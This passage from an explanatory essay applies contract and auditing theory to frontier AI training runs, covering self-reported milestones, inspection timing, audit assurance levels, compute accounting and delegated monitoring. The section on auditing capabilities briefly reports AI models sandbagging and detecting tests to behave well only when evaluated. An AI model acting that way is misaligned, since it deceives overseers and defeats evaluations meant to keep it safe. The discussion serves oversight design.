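This is highest at s ≈ 3.48, where it is 7.753 − 0.355 − 1.739 ≈ 5.66. Green and Taylor don't report this figure; it is calculated here from their equations. The perfect auditor therefore adds about 0.42, or $42 million on a project with a $1 billion prize, and a real auditor would add less.

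Almost all of this gain comes out of the developer's share, which falls from 2.13 to 1.74. The project succeeds about 93 per cent of the time in either case, and what it produces after running costs rises only from 7.37 to 7.40. An investor cares about the whole 0.42, but a public body that values the developer's and the investor's dollars equally would see almost no benefit.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how tempting diversion is. The table repeats both calculations with other values.

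| Developer's gain from diverting a year's money | Payer's return, self-reports | Payer's return, progress observed | Most an auditor can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.25 | 7.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 5.24 | 5.66 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 3.38 | 4.17 | 0.79 |

An auditor who checks progress is therefore worth much less when a company's staff badly want the model to succeed, or when the investor can already track the company's spending through its computing bills.

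The auditor also has less to do than the calculation implies. Under the contract with observed progress, the first breakthrough is due within 3.48 years and the finished model within 4.48, and the payment can depend only on the finishing date. The payer therefore needs to check for the first breakthrough only at the 3.48-year deadline, and only if the model is unfinished and the developer claims to have made the breakthrough. That happens in about 11 per cent of projects, so at $3.2 million an audit, the average cost per project is about $0.34 million.

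That is very cheap for a gain of up to $42 million, but it relies on two strong assumptions, that the payer can commit to the audit and that the audit will catch every false claim. If the audit catches only 80 per cent of them, a developer without the breakthrough on the due date will make a false claim, because it has no reward left to lose and a one in five chance of getting another year's money.

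### Paperwork and the choice of milestone

The payer can get part of the benefit of an auditor without hiring one by making progress reports slightly burdensome. Green and Taylor show that the payer gains if a developer that claims progress after the soft deadline must do a small chore, such as filling in detailed forms. The chore is equally burdensome whether the claim is true or false, and nobody reads the forms for evidence.

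This works because a developer that plans to lie can't avoid filing, while one that makes progress early will often finish the whole project before the soft deadline and never file anything. The filing cost reduces the gain from a false claim, so the payer can allow more time after a claim without inviting lies. Putting a filing cost of 0.05 into the paper's formula raises the payer's return from 5.24 to about 5.28, an increase a tenth as large as the perfect auditor would bring. The benefit disappears if the cost is large. The payer is also worse off than with no paperwork if it demands the forms for every breakthrough from the first day.

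Green and Taylor also find that the payer does better if the hidden first stage is moderately harder than the second, because the contract gives the developer more time for the first. If the first stage is too hard, the project effectively has only one stage. An investor in a training run might therefore put the milestone somewhat after the halfway point of the expected work.

The payer would earn slightly less, about 5.22, if the developer could not observe its own progress, even though the developer would then have nothing to lie about. The small difference suggests that self-reports add little value here. Most of the payer's earnings in this example come from the time limit and the reward for finishing.

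### Setbacks that only the developer sees

The projects in Green and Taylor's model never go backwards, but training runs do. A run may become unstable, or the staff may find a fault in the data and have to start again. These events are a good excuse for a developer that has been diverting money, because an outsider can't easily tell a real setback from an invented one.

*Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies a project that finishes once a fixed period passes without a setback. The developer reports the setbacks, and the payer sees only whether the developer eventually delivers. The developer's main temptation is to report a real setback late and divert money in the meantime. A contract that makes this unprofitable also removes the gain from inventing setbacks.

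The payer gives the developer a time budget, covers its costs, and pays a bonus for each day left at delivery. Suppose the work needs six uninterrupted months. If a setback occurs with eight months left, the developer starts again. If it occurs with three months left, the developer can't finish in time, and it would divert money for those three months if the payer did nothing. The payer therefore chooses at random, with even odds, between cancelling the project and extending the time left to six months. The developer's expected gain is proportional to the time left, so an even chance of six months gives it the same expected gain as the three months it had, and it is no better or worse off for reporting the setback truthfully. If another setback comes too late to finish, the payer chooses at random again.

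A project under this contract can run far over budget and produce nothing even when everyone behaves well. The FBI cancelled a software project in 2005 after spending $170 million, and its director partly blamed the contract, which paid costs plus an award. Feng and colleagues show that this type of contract can be the best available. A late or cancelled training run is therefore only weak evidence of dishonesty for an AI investor.

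The random draw depends on the payer's commitment to carry it out. After a setback, the payer would rather extend a promising project than cancel it, and a developer that can count on extensions can report setbacks forever. Feng and colleagues find that if outsiders can't verify that the payer is drawing at random, developers sometimes stop working after an extension. The payer then does best to offer a longer budget at the start, even though the project is now worth less to the payer, because a longer budget makes late setbacks rarer.

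An auditor might help with this problem too. In *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026), everyone can see the project's progress but not the effort behind it, and a series of short contracts does as well as a long one, so neither side has to make long-term promises. The comparison with Green and Taylor's model is loose because the two differ in other ways, including that the developer here dislikes risk. But it suggests that making progress visible is worth more to a payer whose promises are less credible.

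### When to inspect

If the developer knows in advance when the payer will inspect, it can prepare for the inspection and relax afterwards. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found this pattern in American nursing homes, where inspections are officially unannounced but their timing is fairly predictable. Homes make less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and patients' survival follows the same cycle.

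Random dates prevent this, but they can waste inspections. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) consider a regulator that inspects a firm and publishes what it finds. The firm's quality depends on its effort and on luck, and its profits depend on its reputation. If the regulator mainly wants the firm to make an effort, it should inspect at random with a constant probability, so that an inspection is as likely the day after the last one as a year later. If it mainly wants to know the firm's quality to make decisions, it should inspect at fixed intervals. Soon after an inspection it still has a good idea of the quality, so another visit would teach it little.

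A regulator that wants both should combine the two. After each inspection, it leaves the firm alone for a fixed period. It then inspects some firms immediately, while the rest face a constant chance of inspection. For an AI developer, this might mean six months without an inspection, then a 30 per cent chance of an immediate one, and otherwise a 10 per cent chance each month after that.

The best timing for inspections also depends on the developer's task. If the task is to search for a breakthrough, a developer that diverts money from the search takes longer to finish, so it will probably still be working on a fixed inspection date. An honest developer may well have finished by then, which saves the payer an inspection. Fixed dates are therefore the cheaper deterrent for this kind of work.

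When the goal is instead to prevent accidents, random inspections are cheaper than scheduled ones, at least if they reliably reveal past neglect. A developer that neglects its safeguards may have an accident that ends the project before a distant inspection date arrives, so it worries more about the chance of an inspection next week. If inspections often miss neglect, a second one soon after a clean one will probably miss it too, so the payer should leave a gap between them.

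An investor can therefore reasonably announce the date on which it will check a milestone. But checks on whether a developer's staff review security alerts or keep dangerous-use filters running should usually be unannounced. The same applies to the accord's promise that controls will operate "as intended". However, the model by Varas and colleagues also relies on publication, which the accord doesn't require.

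### Investors, regulators and the threat to stop

Green and Taylor's contract fits an investor in a training run fairly well. The investor wants the model finished, can see whether the developer delivers one that meets the agreed test or earns the expected revenue, and can stop paying. The threat to stop paying is weaker if other investors are eager to step in, since the developer can then raise money elsewhere when its probation ends. Green and Taylor also assume that the project will succeed eventually if the developer keeps working. An investor who doubts this also needs reports to learn whether the project was ever a good idea.

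A regulator is in a much weaker position. Suppose it wants to know whether a developer has built adequate safeguards against misuse. No public event corresponds to the second breakthrough. A model that causes no disaster in its first year may still be unsafe, so the regulator can't withhold a reward until the facts are clear. It usually doesn't fund the developer either, so it can't threaten to cut off funding. The contract also keeps a developer honest about its progress by rewarding it for finishing, which doesn't help a regulator worried that the developer will finish too soon.

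The regulator could perhaps use permission to release a model in place of the money, and a temporary licence that may end at any time in place of probation. But it would struggle to defend random cancellations in court, and it would still lack a final success that everyone can see. For safety, then, self-reports can't replace an audit, though they nearly can for an investor who firmly controls the funding.

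An audit of progress is also useless to a payer who can't act on the result. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) compares basing the developer's pay on a mid-project result with ending the project if that result is bad. If the result depends on luck and reveals nothing about the developer's early effort, basing pay on it adds nothing, but ending bad projects can be very valuable. If the result reveals early effort, both can help. In the paper's model, a payer who can do neither gains nothing from the result.

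In all of these models except the one by Varas and colleagues, the payer sets the terms for reports or payments, but frontier developers often decide for themselves what to disclose. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a company that chooses what to disclose and wants its funding to last as long as possible. If the project looks promising, the company commits only to announcing its completion, and delays that announcement. It promises to reveal a missed milestone only if the investor would otherwise refuse to start funding the project. By this logic, the developers that investors most want to fund will disclose the least about their failures.

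### A self-report from 2026

OpenAI published an unusually detailed progress report in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains the company's record of pretraining loss, the error in a model's predictions before post-training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the figures help competitors see where the company stands, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

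The evaluation group METR examined the figures two days later. They cover 13 models released since 2022, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is a good use of a self-report, but it isn't an audit, because outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's numbers without the private code and the original models.

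Even if every number is right, people can disagree about what the numbers mean. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. On that reading, the jump is partly a delayed catch-up, not a new and lasting pace. The loss figures alone can't settle this, but the developer's records of computing power and failed runs would help.

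The loss also leaves out whatever happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success on tasks. METR has since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which might explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend while two broader measures of capability didn't (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

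OpenAI had little obvious reason to falsify these figures, since no payment or permission depended on them. That could change if companies adopt a proposal by Pachocki, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes. Each company would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone. A company near a limit would gain by reporting a higher loss than it had achieved, or by claiming the monitoring milestone too early.

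The second of these is a false claim of progress, as in Green and Taylor's model, but the proposal has no equivalent of that model's short final deadline. A company that made the claim would win the right to continue, with no date by which the truth had to emerge. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One drawback, Lorica reports, is that companies would have more reason to push reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure. Even an auditor who confirmed every loss figure would miss that shift.

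A report on how much AI speeds up a developer's own research would raise a more basic difficulty. For example, a developer might tell regulators that AI has not significantly sped up its progress, while telling investors that AI's help in building new models was a major factor in its recent gains.

Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a good deal to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, because the remaining work is getting harder or people are still the bottleneck. "Significant" and "major" also have no agreed threshold. Green and Taylor's payer can ask whether the first breakthrough has happened because both sides know what would count as one. An investor or regulator who cares about AI-driven research would have to choose a measure, such as the time a fixed set of research tasks takes with and without AI, before an auditor would have a claim to test.

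## Judging what an audit of a training run can establish

In Townsend's model, an investor who pays for a check always learns the truth, but nobody sells such a check for a training run. The payer can buy a few weeks or months of an expert's time, with access to some of the developer's models, records and staff, and the expert gives an opinion that may be wrong. How likely it is to be wrong depends largely on which of the developer's claims the payer wants to test.

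Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Auditing* what such audits could cover and how much confidence each kind deserves. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote auditing, so they may be inclined to think audits useful, but they specify what each kind would miss.

### Computing power

An auditor can estimate the computation used to train a model from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the speed they sustained, then compare the result with the developer's records of which projects used which chips. The two figures can differ even if nobody is lying, because chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory and recalculate them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

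The difference matters near a legal threshold. At the same ratio, the chips would perform about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations in a run declared at 7 × 10²⁵, just over California's threshold of 10²⁶. The auditor can't say if the run exceeds the threshold until someone decides whether repeated operations count.

### Data and saved models

To check claims about data, the auditor needs the training files and logs of what the computers read and when. Even in a months-long audit like those Brundage and colleagues describe, the auditor would see only part of the data. A sample can show that hazardous material is present, but a clean sample is weak evidence that the rest contains none. The developer might also hand over files that it never used in training.

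Saved copies help an auditor check whether the logged data produced the model. The auditor can take one copy, train it on the data logged between that copy and the next, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If someone has altered the log, the two should differ.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for inspecting large training runs is built on this idea. Chips would occasionally store snapshots of the model they were training, and developers would keep enough records to show inspectors how the training had produced those snapshots. Inspectors would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could assemble a secret cluster.

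The match is never perfect, because small rounding differences build up between one run and the next. The auditor has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest developer might hide changes within it. Reruns also take a lot of computing power, so the auditor can check only a sample. Suppose the log divides a run into 1,000 stretches and the auditor reruns 50 of them at random. If the developer falsified 100 stretches, the auditor will almost certainly rerun at least one of them. If it falsified only 10, the chance is about 40 per cent. The reruns would use 5 per cent of the original computing power, or nearly three days on a cluster of 50,000 chips that took 58 days to train the model.

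The most important part of the run may be a short stretch of post-training that shapes the model's refusals, so the auditor should probably rerun more of the late stages than a purely random sample would include.

Some later proposals would have software on the cluster sign the logs automatically, which would make them harder to forge afterwards. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that such software can't simply treat everything that enters a cluster during training as training data, or everything that leaves it as the finished model. Somebody still has to check what the signed records refer to.

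### Capabilities

To check a claim about what a model can do, the auditor reruns some of the developer's tests and adds others that the developer hasn't seen. The auditor also needs a version of the model without safeguards, since refusals reveal little about what the model can do. A further step is to confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures that would let auditors recognise a model.

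A success in these tests is better evidence than a failure. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but a model that fails may have been given a weak test or may have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Auditing is also difficult because models often notice signs that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider decline in people's ability to oversee AI systems. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

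If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, it will pass the audit and may still misbehave in use. More test questions of the same kind won't fix this, but records of how the model behaves in real work might. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses both awareness of tests and whether test results carry over to real conditions, and OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment. An outside auditor who gets only a test account has no such records.

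### Safeguards

To check safeguards, an auditor can switch the filters on and off, try to get around them, and read the checklists staff completed before release. Interviews with people in different teams help show whether staff follow the written policy.

An audit's findings may stop applying to the product in use, because the developer can later give the model a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and they want conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. Desai points to a new American scheme for certifying AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. That is frequent for an audit, but a developer could change a filter many times between tests.

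An auditor can also assess each part of a system correctly and still misjudge the whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary chat may still do harm when a program links many smaller requests together. Similarly, a company may protect its public product well with filters but secure its stored models poorly. A thief who takes a model can run it without the filters, which would make a favourable report on them irrelevant. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

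### What the developer doesn't show

Suppose a developer lists 20 training runs, and the auditor checks them all and finds every record accurate. If there was a twenty-first run, the auditor has missed it, and checking the first 20 more carefully wouldn't have helped. This completeness problem applies to models as well as runs, because a developer may have research versions, partner previews and customer-specific versions, some of them riskier than the well-known product the auditor examined.

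Financial auditors check whether records are complete separately from whether they are accurate. They check that recorded sales are real by starting from the accounts and looking for the goods. To find missing sales, they start from another source, such as delivery notes, and look for the matching entries in the accounts. An auditor of a training run can use chip and electricity records in place of delivery notes.

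Compute accounting applies the same method to chips. The auditor calculates how many operations the developer's chips could have performed, subtracts every use the developer has proved, and checks whether enough is left to hide a run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts that describe each job without revealing commercial secrets and must add up to the full capacity of the data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar scheme in which each signed certificate records the computing power behind it, so a developer could account for all its chips' time only by handing over every certificate.

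To rule out an undeclared frontier run, an audit must leave very little of the developer's computing power unexplained. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 200,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A run at California's threshold would take only 4 per cent of that, so a developer that accounted for 95 per cent of its computing power could still have carried out an undeclared frontier run with the rest. Repeated operations, which added half as much again in the earlier example, could easily make the accounts uncertain by more than this.

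The method also depends on knowing how many chips the developer has, including any that it rents. One proposed remedy is a chip that periodically reports its activity and loses some functions if it receives no confirmation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimated that it would take less than a year. A few months later, Brundage and colleagues still considered compute accounting technically challenging, and expected auditors in less demanding audits to accept the developer's figures without checking them. Related tools that let an auditor run tests without either side revealing its secrets have worked only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

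Simpler methods can help in the meantime. The auditor can choose logs at random instead of accepting the developer's selection, or compare internal documents with public ones. The payer can offer a reward to employees who report hidden runs. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may do. None of these methods proves that a list is complete, though some make an omission riskier for the developer.

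### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far to rely on an audit's conclusion. The last column of the table shows when they thought, as of January 2026, each level would be practical.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an outside interface, and a few private documents | Private tests, limited attempts to break safeguards, interviews with key staff | Available |
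| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs and data, computing records, decision records | Reruns of company tests, searches for sandbagging, comparison of policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and detailed computing accounts | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
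| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and facilities at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware inspection, unannounced visits, rewards for informants | Possibly late 2027 |

They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain.

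The most important difference between the levels is whether the auditor can catch a developer that tries to deceive. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the developer at its word and looks for glaring problems. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can find careless work, selective reporting of good test results, and policies that staff ignore, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the developer isn't actively hiding anything. Auditors at both levels can find errors but are unlikely to find fraud, and neither level would reveal an undeclared run.

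An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, including large undeclared runs if the records of computing use are good enough, but a company that had tampered with the monitoring tools might still escape detection. Only AAL-4 is meant for a company that will try almost anything to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest using it to check, for example, an agreement between the United States and China. When they wrote, they thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

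The audits that a payer can realistically buy are best at finding honest mistakes, which is a problem for a payer who hoped to deter lies. They still have some value as a deterrent. An AAL-2 auditor has a good chance of noticing when a developer reports only its best test results, a fairly ordinary form of dishonesty, but is much less likely to catch a developer that hides an entire run.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The White House accord doesn't make this distinction. Desai warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and that customers might mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system.

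### How far audits have got

Nobody appears to have published an audit rated AAL-2 or higher by early December 2026. The closest is probably METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

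That result is useful to whoever pays for the audit, because an outsider with inside information accepted the developer's main conclusion and questioned another. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR's access resembles AAL-2, but its review covers one category of risk, while an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's practices more broadly.

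Two weeks earlier, METR had published a much lighter review of another part of the same report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Reviewers in this position can judge whether an argument's conclusions follow from its stated facts, but they have no independent way to check those facts. A payer who saw only METR's name on the two reviews might give them equal weight.

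Outside auditors' access is improving. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as computing and training information, is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees had company equipment and office space.

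OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Further pilots may come from AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing but doesn't aim to become an auditor itself. Brundage mentions plans for some in *The Launch of AVERI*.

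### How much a clean audit should change the payer's mind

A payer can put a number on the difference between a weak audit and a strong one. Suppose the payer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer's statement is false, and the auditor wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true statements. If the detection rate is q, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a statement is false after a clean audit as

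0.2 × (1 − q) / [0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × 0.95].

The table gives the results for two detection rates, along with the corresponding figures for a statement that the auditor rejects.

| Detection rate | Chance of falsehood before the audit | After a clean audit | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 80% |

A clean result from the weak audit should hardly change the payer's mind. A rejection is more informative, because the auditor rejects false statements four times as often as true ones. The main reason to commission a weak audit is therefore to catch a problem.

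Repeating the weak audit is a poor substitute for a better one. About nine clean results from audits with a 20 per cent detection rate would reassure the payer as much as one clean result from an audit with an 80 per cent rate, but only if each audit's misses were independent of the others'. Auditors who see the same documents will tend to miss the same things. Even with independent audits, a developer that told the truth would have only a 63 per cent chance of passing all nine.

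A single detection rate can also mislead the payer, because an auditor may be good at finding errors and bad at finding deception. Suppose the 20 per cent consists of a 15 per cent chance of an honest error and a 5 per cent chance of deliberate concealment, and the auditor catches 80 per cent of errors but never catches concealment. After a clean audit, the chance of an error falls to 3.6 per cent, but the chance of concealment rises to 6 per cent. The payer should therefore be more confident that the statement is true, but no more confident that the developer is honest.

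### Contracts for an audit that may be wrong

When audits are unreliable, the contract should change as well as the payer's beliefs. If audits are always accurate, the payer does well to audit at random and punish liars heavily. Duncan and Nolan (2019), in *Disputes, debt, and equity*, study whether this advice holds when the auditor makes mistakes. In their model, the borrower dislikes risk, the lender can commit to a plan of audits, and each audit result makes some levels of income look likelier than others but doesn't establish the true one.

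When audits sometimes reject true claims, heavy penalties fall on some honest developers. Suppose a false milestone claim would gain a developer $50 million, and an auditor catches 80 per cent of false claims but also rejects 5 per cent of true ones. A $12.5 million penalty is enough to deter lying if the payer audits every claim, but the penalty has to be $575 million if the payer audits only one in ten. An honest developer then has a 1 in 200 chance of losing $575 million, instead of a 1 in 20 chance of losing $12.5 million. Its average loss rises from $0.6 million to $2.9 million, and a small company might not survive the larger penalty. An honest developer may well prefer a contract with more audits and smaller penalties, even if it has to pay for the extra audits.

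Penalties have a second limit. An auditor may correctly find that a borrower has lied without learning how much the borrower is hiding. The lender then can't set the penalty at the most that any liar could pay, because a borrower who is hiding less couldn't pay it.

Duncan and Nolan show that when audits are imperfect and cheap enough, the best contract is again an ordinary loan, with an audit of every low report. With perfect audits, it is never best to audit any report with certainty, so audit errors are the reason to check every low report. If imperfect audits are expensive, random checks may again be best.

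In a numerical example, they vary how much the auditor can see. The borrower's return depends on nine pieces of good or bad luck, and the auditor observes some of them. If the auditor observes none, the best contract is a fixed payment with no audits. If the auditor observes one or two, the best contract is an ordinary loan. As the auditor observes more, the best contract becomes more like a share in the business, and the lender audits some reports of high returns and rewards borrowers found to have told the truth.

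Simple terms work better when the audit signal is weak, because every extra term requires the auditor to tell two cases apart. If the auditor can't reliably distinguish an income of 80 from one of 90, setting different payments for them exposes an honest borrower to bad luck and does little to discourage a dishonest one. *Disputes, Debt and Equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, mentions a 1995 model by Haubrich in which efficient contracts rarely use weakly informative audits.

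An investor in a training run can apply the same reasoning to milestones. An AAL-1 auditor might distinguish a model that passes a test comfortably from one that fails badly, but not a score of 81 from a score of 84. The investor should then set one payment for reaching a pass mark, rather than pay more for each extra point. If the auditor can't find undeclared runs, the investor shouldn't pay for an opinion on whether there was one.

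How far the result applies depends on how much the developer dislikes risk. A large company with many shareholders could easily absorb a wrongful loss of $12.5 million, so Duncan and Nolan's argument for smaller penalties is stronger for a start-up. A wrongful penalty from a regulator may also keep a safe and useful model off the market, which harms the public as well as the developer.

California's good-faith exemption also protects against wrongful penalties. To overcome it, the state would need evidence of what a developer's staff knew when they made a false statement. An AAL-1 auditor who reruns a test and gets a different score does not have that evidence. An AAL-2 auditor who also reads the internal decision records might find it, but only if the developer hands over the relevant ones.

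## Choosing between checking yourself and sharing one auditor

A frontier developer usually must satisfy many payers. Investors want to know whether a run is on schedule, insurers and large customers want to know how the model might fail, and governments want to know whether it is dangerous. Their demands overlap. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US government wants a national law partly to reduce the burden of complying with a patchwork of state rules. Each payer could send its own experts, or they could all rely on one auditor.

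### When one check can serve many payers

Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, worked out when many lenders should hand their checking to a single agent. Suppose n payers need the same information, and one check costs K. If they all check, they spend nK. If nobody checks, the developer's poor incentives cost them S in total. A single delegate costs K for the check plus D, the cost of keeping the delegate honest. Sharing is worthwhile when

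K + D ≤ the smaller of nK and S.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 payers would lose $10 million between them if nobody checked a developer's report, and that an audit costs $3.2 million. Twelve audits would cost $38.4 million, more than they could save. One shared audit is worthwhile if keeping the auditor honest costs less than $6.8 million. With only two payers, separate audits would cost $6.4 million, so sharing one is cheaper only if keeping the auditor honest costs less than $3.2 million. Separate audits also raise the risk of leaks. If each audit has a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak, 12 audits have an 11 per cent chance of causing at least one.

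Without a delegate, the payers may get no audit. If they share the $10 million loss equally, each stands to lose about $0.8 million, and none will spend $3.2 million to prevent it. If one of them stands to lose $4 million, it will pay for an audit alone, and the other 11 will benefit without paying if they learn the result. Each payer therefore has a reason to wait for another with more at stake to pay, which economists call free-riding. *Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides on banking (Martinez-Miera, 2025), lists the absence of free-riding among the advantages of having one bank do the checking.

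The auditor's fee raises the same problem, because anyone who expects to read the report anyway has little reason to help pay for it. This helps explain why the audited company so often pays. Another solution is a law that requires the audit, so that nobody has to volunteer to pay. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked the US Senate to make audits of AI models mandatory and independent.

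Payers can also reduce duplicate checking without a delegate. In a 1995 paper by Andrew Winton, lenders hold claims of different priority, and only some of them need to check. In an AI company, the investors who are repaid last have the most to lose and so the most reason to check.

### One loan

The cost of keeping a delegate honest is the hardest part of the condition to estimate. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, calculates it for a simple example. A borrower needs $1 million for a project that has an 80 per cent chance of returning $1.4 million and otherwise returns $1 million. The borrower must raise the money from 10,000 investors with $100 each, who want an average return of 5 per cent. Only the borrower sees how the project turns out. The investors can only threaten to close the business, which would leave nothing for anyone.

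If nobody checks, the investors demand $1,312,500 and close the business if they get less. They receive this sum 80 per cent of the time, so on average they get the $1.05 million they want. The other 20 per cent of the time, the borrower has only $1 million and can't pay, so the investors destroy a business worth $1 million. The average loss, S, is $200,000.

If investors could see the outcome, they would accept $1 million when that was all the borrower had, and they would never need to close the business. But a check costs each investor $200, or $2 million in total, so none of them would check to protect a $100 investment.

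Suppose a banker collects the investors' money as deposits, makes the loan and does the checking for $200. The depositors can't see what the banker learns, or even whether the banker checks. But they can use the same threat as before. The banker promises them a fixed sum, and they close the bank if it pays less.

This achieves nothing if the bank makes only one loan. The bank must promise depositors more than $1 million for them to receive $1.05 million on average. It therefore fails whenever the borrower has only $1 million, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and the loss is as large as before. The banker also has no reason to check, because nothing recovered from a struggling borrower would be enough to save the bank.

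### Two loans and more

Now suppose the banker lends to two such borrowers, whose results are independent. Both do well 64 per cent of the time, one does 32 per cent of the time, and neither does 4 per cent of the time. If the bank can survive one bad loan, it pays its depositors 96 per cent of the time, and it must promise them $2,187,500 in total to give them their expected return of 5 per cent.

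If one loan goes bad, the bank recovers $1 million from it and needs at least $1,187,500 from the good one to survive. It must charge slightly more than that, or the banker will gain nothing by checking. At $1,188,750 per loan, the banker keeps $1,250 when one loan goes bad. This happens 32 per cent of the time, so the $1,250 is worth $400 on average, exactly the cost of checking both borrowers.

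The delegation cost, D, is $100,800 per loan and has two parts. The bank fails 4 per cent of the time and each failure loses $2 million, an average of $40,000 for each of its two loans. The banker also makes a profit of $60,800 per loan after the cost of checking, mostly when both borrowers do well. Diamond gives D as $140,800, which adds the failure cost of both loans to the profit on one. The borrower's gain confirms the lower figure. Each borrower owes $123,750 less than it would without the bank and pays in full 80 per cent of the time, so it saves $99,000 on average. This equals the $200,000 loss without checks, minus $200 for the check and $100,800 for delegation.

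The table extends the example to more loans, using the cheapest loan that still gives the banker a reason to check.

| Independent loans | Chance that the bank fails | Interest rate on each loan | K + D per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | at least 31.25% | over $200,000 |
| 2 | 4% | 18.9% | $101,000 |
| 6 | 1.7% | 13.6% | $59,000 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 11.3% | $41,000 |
| 100 | 0.07% | 7.6% | $11,000 |
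| No limit | 0% | 6.3% | $200 |

The cost of delegation falls as a bank makes more loans because the share that go bad becomes more predictable. One borrower in six may easily fail, but half of a hundred independent borrowers almost never will. A large bank can therefore promise its depositors a payment it can almost always make, because the good loans cover the bad ones.

### Why the delegate is a bank

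The fixed promise gives the banker a reason to check the loans honestly. Once the depositors have been paid, the banker keeps every extra dollar that checking recovers, but gets nothing if the bank fails. The depositors only need to notice whether they have been paid, so they don't have to understand the loans or watch the banker.

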